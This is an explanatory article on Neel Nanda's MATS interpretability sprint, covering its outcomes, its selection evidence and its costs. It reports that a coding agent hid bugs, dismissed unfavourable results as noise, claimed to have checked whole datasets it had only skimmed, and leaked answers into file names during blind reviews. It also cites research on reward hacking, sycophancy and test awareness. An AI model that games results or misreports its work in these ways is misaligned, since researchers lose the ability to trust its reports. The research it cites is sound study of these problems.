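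Continuing the project cost much more than many beginners could pay themselves. In a funding request, *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, Wong put the computing bill for November and December 2025 at $7,909. Michael Clark, who uses the code for other research, commented on the request that the results replicate. Wong, Engels and Nanda turned the project into a paper listed by the ICLR 2026 conference, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. They added a second setting, in which a medical chatbot earns rewards for flattering users. A later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, has three settings.

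Another pair from the same cohort pivoted. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues published their sprint report, *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, in January 2026 and said they did not plan to investigate its test environments further. They kept studying the broader question of why models misbehave and wrote two more pieces on it during the programme. A pair that pivots can therefore still use much of what it has learned. Kroiz had also worked with a different partner during the exploration phase. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua describe that project in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, which reports evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

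### Language models as research tools

Nanda thinks anyone entering the field without using language models is making a mistake. In a July 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the models were bad at matching experts but fairly good at junior-level work, which makes them most useful to people new to a field.

Nanda finds that people use language models too passively. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper can easily think they understand the paper when they don't. He suggests summarising the paper in one's own words and asking the model what is missing, or asking it for exercises. Models' feedback also tends to be flattering, so he recommends pretending that someone else wrote the work and wants brutally honest criticism.

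Nanda advises people doing tutorials to write the code themselves and use a model only as a tutor. For research, he advises using models heavily for coding, but if a model wrote most of the original code, he recommends rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing. In September 2025 he preferred tools that make it easy to read the code over agents that work more independently, and he expected this advice to become outdated quickly.

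By early 2026, one MATS fellow in Turner and Cloud's stream was using Claude Code, a coding agent, for all coding. The fellow found it very good at quickly writing code that ran, but bad at scientific judgement. It hid bugs and dismissed unfavourable results as noise. It would claim to have checked a whole dataset after searching for a few keywords or reading under a tenth of the examples. When the fellow asked for a blind review, in which the reviewer should not know what a dataset was meant to show, the agent often put the answer in the file name. These are one person's observations of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

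Faster coding also let the fellow run more experiments than they could follow. The fellow could manage two at a time, but when they tried four, all four had critical logical flaws. Computing power was less of a constraint, because MATS paid for it. The fellow switched from running two processors for eight hours overnight to running 32 for half an hour, which used the same 16 processor-hours and produced results the same morning.

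Coding agents change which skills are worth practising. Writing and debugging experiments gives the quickest feedback in Nanda's ranking, which is partly why beginners start there, but it is also the work that agents took over first. Beginners still need enough practice at it to recognise bad code, and Nanda expects the deeper engineering skills needed for large, complex codebases to be harder to automate. Beginners can now spend more of a mini-project reading the data, choosing baselines and working out how a result could be wrong. In the truth-probe example, an agent could have written all the code in an afternoon, but the beginner would still have had to notice that the training statements contained no negations.

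## What participants gained and how well the sprint selects

Most of the papers and jobs Nanda reports belong to the fellows he admitted to the research phase, whom he had already picked as the best of their intake. Most participants leave after the exploration phase, and he has published much less about how they did.

### People in the exploration phase

In August 2025, Nanda reported that the median participant rated the phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The phase takes the equivalent of three and a half full-time weeks, so by that rating it was worth roughly five to nine weeks of the alternative.

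Nanda did not give the number of responses or say whether people answered before learning if they had advanced. If all 32 participants answered, at least 16 gave the median rating or higher. Only eight people advanced, so at least eight of the 24 he turned down must have rated the phase that highly too. The rating is less reassuring if few people answered, since those who disliked the phase had less reason to reply.

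Nanda also reported that five people who did not advance in MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 cohort, found other mentors in that cohort as a result of taking part, and that he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. If he turned down about 24 people, as he planned to in later rounds, about a fifth of them found a mentor and a third or more worked on a paper, though the two groups may overlap. Because people sprint in pairs, the eight to ten people probably wrote four or five papers. Nanda did not say how many were accepted at conferences.

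Some older evidence comes from late 2023, when many trainees chose to audit the phase with no chance of advancing. Rocket and colleagues took this, along with testimonials, as a sign that the phase was likely worthwhile even for people who did not progress. The auditors clearly expected to learn something, since they could not win a place, but their choice is weaker evidence of how much they learned.

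### Fellows in the research phase

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences. Many of the MATS papers were too recent to have finished peer review. He wrote in one place that all recent fellows had published a paper as joint first author at a top machine learning conference, but in a footnote he wrote that almost all had.

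Either version is high for MATS. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 30% to 50% of respondents from the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts reported a paper at a top conference. The share was higher for winter 2023-24, but that was seven of only ten respondents. For the extension that ran from April to July 2024, MATS reported that 75% of fellows published their results in some form and that 57% of those, or 43% of all fellows, got into a conference. These comparisons are imperfect because the survey and the extension probably both include some of Nanda's own fellows, and because other streams have less reason to aim for a machine learning conference than Nanda's, where the plan for the whole twelve weeks is to write such a paper.

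Nanda's fellows have continued to publish since then. The reward-hacking project that Wong began in a sprint appeared at ICLR 2026, a top machine learning conference. ML Anthology's page *Nanda, Neel* lists at least five other ICLR 2026 papers that Nanda co-authored, though it does not show which ones came out of MATS.

Nanda counted seven former fellows doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies and two leading research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom, a fellow of Nanda's in winter 2023-24, fits the second description, since MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists him as the institute's Head of Model Transparency. The seven are about 14% of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored, according to Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview. MATS has since raised the number of people he has worked with to about 60 but has not updated the job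 figures. Across all its streams, MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, a much broader category than interpretability jobs at a few companies.

The results from MATS 8.0 are the best evidence that beginners can do well quickly. Five of its eight fellows had little experience with mechanistic interpretability. By halfway through the programme, some of the cohort had helped explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing buggy code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Others had explored new ways to interpret reasoning models. But people new to interpretability can still be able researchers, and Nanda had watched all eight work for five weeks before he admitted them. He has also taken people who already had several good interpretability papers, including Conmy and Josh Engels.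 He reports that they say he still added a fair amount of value.

Papers and jobs are also an imperfect measure of what people learned. In the alumni survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional connections, and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. A fellow can get a job partly because Nanda recommends them, which is valuable to the fellow but isn't research skill. The survey covered all of MATS, not just Nanda's stream, and MATS warns that it was optional and that more successful alumni were more likely to respond.

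### Nanda's trainees in the 2026 selection data

Other mentors' choices could provide a check on Nanda's judgement. A set of 31 analyses of MATS's selection records, dated 10 May 2026, includes a small audit of people he had trained. MATS (2026) describes the set as a comprehensive analysis to inform selection for autumn 2026. The set lists no author, and a language model may have done some of the work, since the notes refer to rules kept in "project memory", a phrase common among users of AI coding agents.

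About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, not counting applicants to Nanda's separate process. Language models graded their applications. In the empirical track, about 600 people advanced on a combined score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Some others advanced by special routes. Mentors then ranked the people they wanted, and everyone they ranked got an offer or a place on the waiting list.

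In MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 23 of Nanda's trainees appear in this general pool:

| Group | People | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the final stage of the empirical track | 791 | 147 (19%) |
| Nanda's trainees | 23 | 13 (57%) |
| Trainees who passed the general screen | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Trainees who failed the general screen | 14 | 8 (57%) |

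The trainees did three times as well as the final-stage pool, even though the two groups had almost the same average application score (2.42 against 2.46). There were only 23 trainees, so the 95% confidence interval for their rate is wide (37% to 74%), but even its lower end is well above the pool's 19%.

This result may reflect selection rather than training. Nanda had already selected these people with a research task lasting at least 12 hours, and they may have been better researchers than their applications suggested when the training began. To separate the two explanations, one would need to follow the applicants who narrowly missed the exploration phase and count how many of them mentors ranked.

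The rankings may also be Nanda's own. He runs his admissions in parallel with the general process, and MATS notes that the eight trainees who failed the screen must have reached the rankings by some other path, possibly his. Eight is also about the number of people he planned to admit. If all eight were his choices, other mentors ranked five of the remaining 15 trainees, or 33%, with an interval of roughly 15% to 58%. That range includes the 19% for the whole pool, so most of the apparent advantage could come from counting Nanda's own decisions as independent support for his selections.

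Another figure fits this explanation. Some applicants reached the final stage because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. Mentors ranked nine of the 15 recommended only for Nanda's stream, compared with 13 of the 118 recommended for other streams.

A training effect is possible, given the dates. General applications closed on 18 January 2026, and the exploration phase began on 2 February. If the 23 were in that phase, they applied before the training, while many of the mentors probably made their decisions during or after it. The 23 could have improved in between. They could also have met mentors, since Conmy offered to interview people from the sprint, an introduction that other applicants lacked.

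MATS concludes that the score correctly placed the 14 below the bar, but leaves open whether Nanda can see talent that the score doesn't capture. The first conclusion is doubtful because the reported cutoff is 0.00 and the 14 averaged 2.12, which would put them above it. Either one of these numbers is wrong or something other than the score kept them out. MATS had no mentor ratings for the summer 2026 cohort at the time, so it could not check whether the people Nanda favoured went on to do better than those who scored higher. It also advises readers not to put much weight on such a small group.

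### How well other tests predict research performance

The same records are stronger evidence that written applications predict little. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three cohorts. (The accompanying summary says under 25% in every cohort, which contradicts the last two figures.) The features include education, a coding score and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like publication record.

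Even these percentages are probably too high. The cohorts had 57, 67 and 55 fellows, and in groups that small, random features would explain some of the variation by luck. In the first cohort, three to five random features would explain 5% to 9% of it on average, so the 8% found there may be due to chance. In the other two cohorts, which used seven to nine features, the same number of random ones would explain 11% to 17%.

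The coding test did no better at predicting mentors' ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time. Among admitted applicants, however, the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings was -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

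This doesn't show that coding ability is useless for research. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and those with low coding scores usually got in because something else about them was impressive. This can hide a real relationship between coding ability and research performance. If a programme admits anyone who is excellent at either coding or research design, all the weak coders it admits will be excellent at research design, so coding scores will look unrelated or even negatively related to performance. The same problem affects MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which reports a correlation of only 0.05 between application scores and results on a five-hour research engineering task set by one group of mentors. All 87 people who completed the task had already passed several rounds of selection.

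The ratings also do a poor job of distinguishing between a fellow's different strengths. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, yet a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates everything about them highly.

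MATS therefore has good reason to look for better tests, and a trial of the actual work is an obvious candidate. But neither Nanda nor MATS has published sprint scores alongside later ratings, which would help show how well the sprint selects, and MATS left his stream out of its stream-by-stream comparisons. Even a correlation between sprint scores and Nanda's own later ratings would be weak evidence, because he judges the sprint and then supervises the people he chose. Independent ratings of the finished papers would be more convincing, especially if he also admitted a few pairs from just below his cutoff.

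### Costs to participants

Nanda is open about the drawbacks of the phase, and his replies vary in how much they help.

The competition is stressful because participants know that about three in four of them will miss out. Needing a partner probably keeps people cooperative, as Nanda says, but it doesn't change those odds. Having a backup plan may do more to reduce the stress. If the 23 trainees in the general pool came from the early 2026 phase, roughly 70% of that phase's entrants had a backup, because they had also applied to MATS by the ordinary route.

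Nanda's reply about the lack of structure is that people get out what they put in. Leaving participants to organise themselves is a reasonable way to select them for a research phase in which they will mostly work without him, but it is a worse way to teach. Someone who already knows how to organise their own research will get more out of three unstructured weeks than someone who came to learn how.

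The timetable excludes people more arbitrarily. In winter, events held from 5pm to 8pm UK time run from 1am to 4am in Singapore and from 10.30pm to 1.30am in India. Making the events optional works for talks, which Nanda could record, but less well for meeting a sprint partner. A participant in Singapore may also struggle to find a partner who works the same hours.

The phase is hardest for people with jobs. They can perhaps fit the preparation into evenings and weekends, but they need two weeks off for the sprint. The phase takes about 140 hours, on top of the application task, for roughly a one-in-four chance of a place. The stipend partly makes up for this if they can take leave, but it does little for someone who would have to resign.

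Nanda also admits that his assessments are very noisy. More hours of evidence should reduce the noise, but sprints add other sources of it. If only one in five beginners' ideas is good, as in the earlier illustration of repeated sprints, a strong pair will often spend its two weeks on a bad one. Nanda's willingness to reward a careful negative result partly protects such pairs. Participants also depend on their partners, and a good researcher in a poor pair has no second project to show.

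### Whether two weeks can show research taste

According to Nanda, people learn to run experiments within hours but need months to find out whether their ideas are good. A two-week sprint might therefore favour fast coders over people with good research taste. A pair chooses its main problem only once, or twice if it pivots, so a promising result after ten working days may come more from luck than from judgement.

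However, a mentor can assess learners quickly even when their own feedback is slow, because an experienced researcher can often see that an experiment is badly designed before anyone runs it. If a pair makes two real decisions a day about what to try next, it makes about 20 during the sprint, and a mentor who looked at them all would learn a lot about the pair's judgement. But Nanda has about 16 projects to compare and probably sees most of those decisions only through the write-up, after the pair has turned them into a neat account.

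His verdict on them would also be one person's opinion, and experts often disagree about research taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only strongly held judgements. The proposals were written by language models and had no results attached, so a finished sprint should be easier to judge. Even so, another mentor might well pick a different four pairs from the same 16.

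A short written test seems unlikely to solve this. For summer 2026, MATS asked some applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade, so the test measured something mentors value. But the 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as the top group.

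A mentor who plans to supply research taste may accept a selection process that misses some of it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said he finds it striking how much more productive people are when they can iterate fast. Conmy makes the same trade-off explicitly, saying he finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. Fellows seem to gain taste slowly. Rocket and colleagues found that fellows across all of MATS in winter 2023-24 rated their taste 1.35 points higher out of 10 after the programme, compared with 1.53 for technical depth and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge.

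The objection has more force once fellows leave and must choose problems without Nanda. It also gains force as coding agents improve, because a pair's speed then depends more on its tools. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, Fable 5, agreed with researchers' preferences 60% of the time. They estimated 77% for experienced humans, so people still had an advantage at judging ideas. Nanda could assess that judgment more directly by asking pairs to record why they chose each experiment, as he already recommends for larger projects, and reading those notes before he looks at the results.
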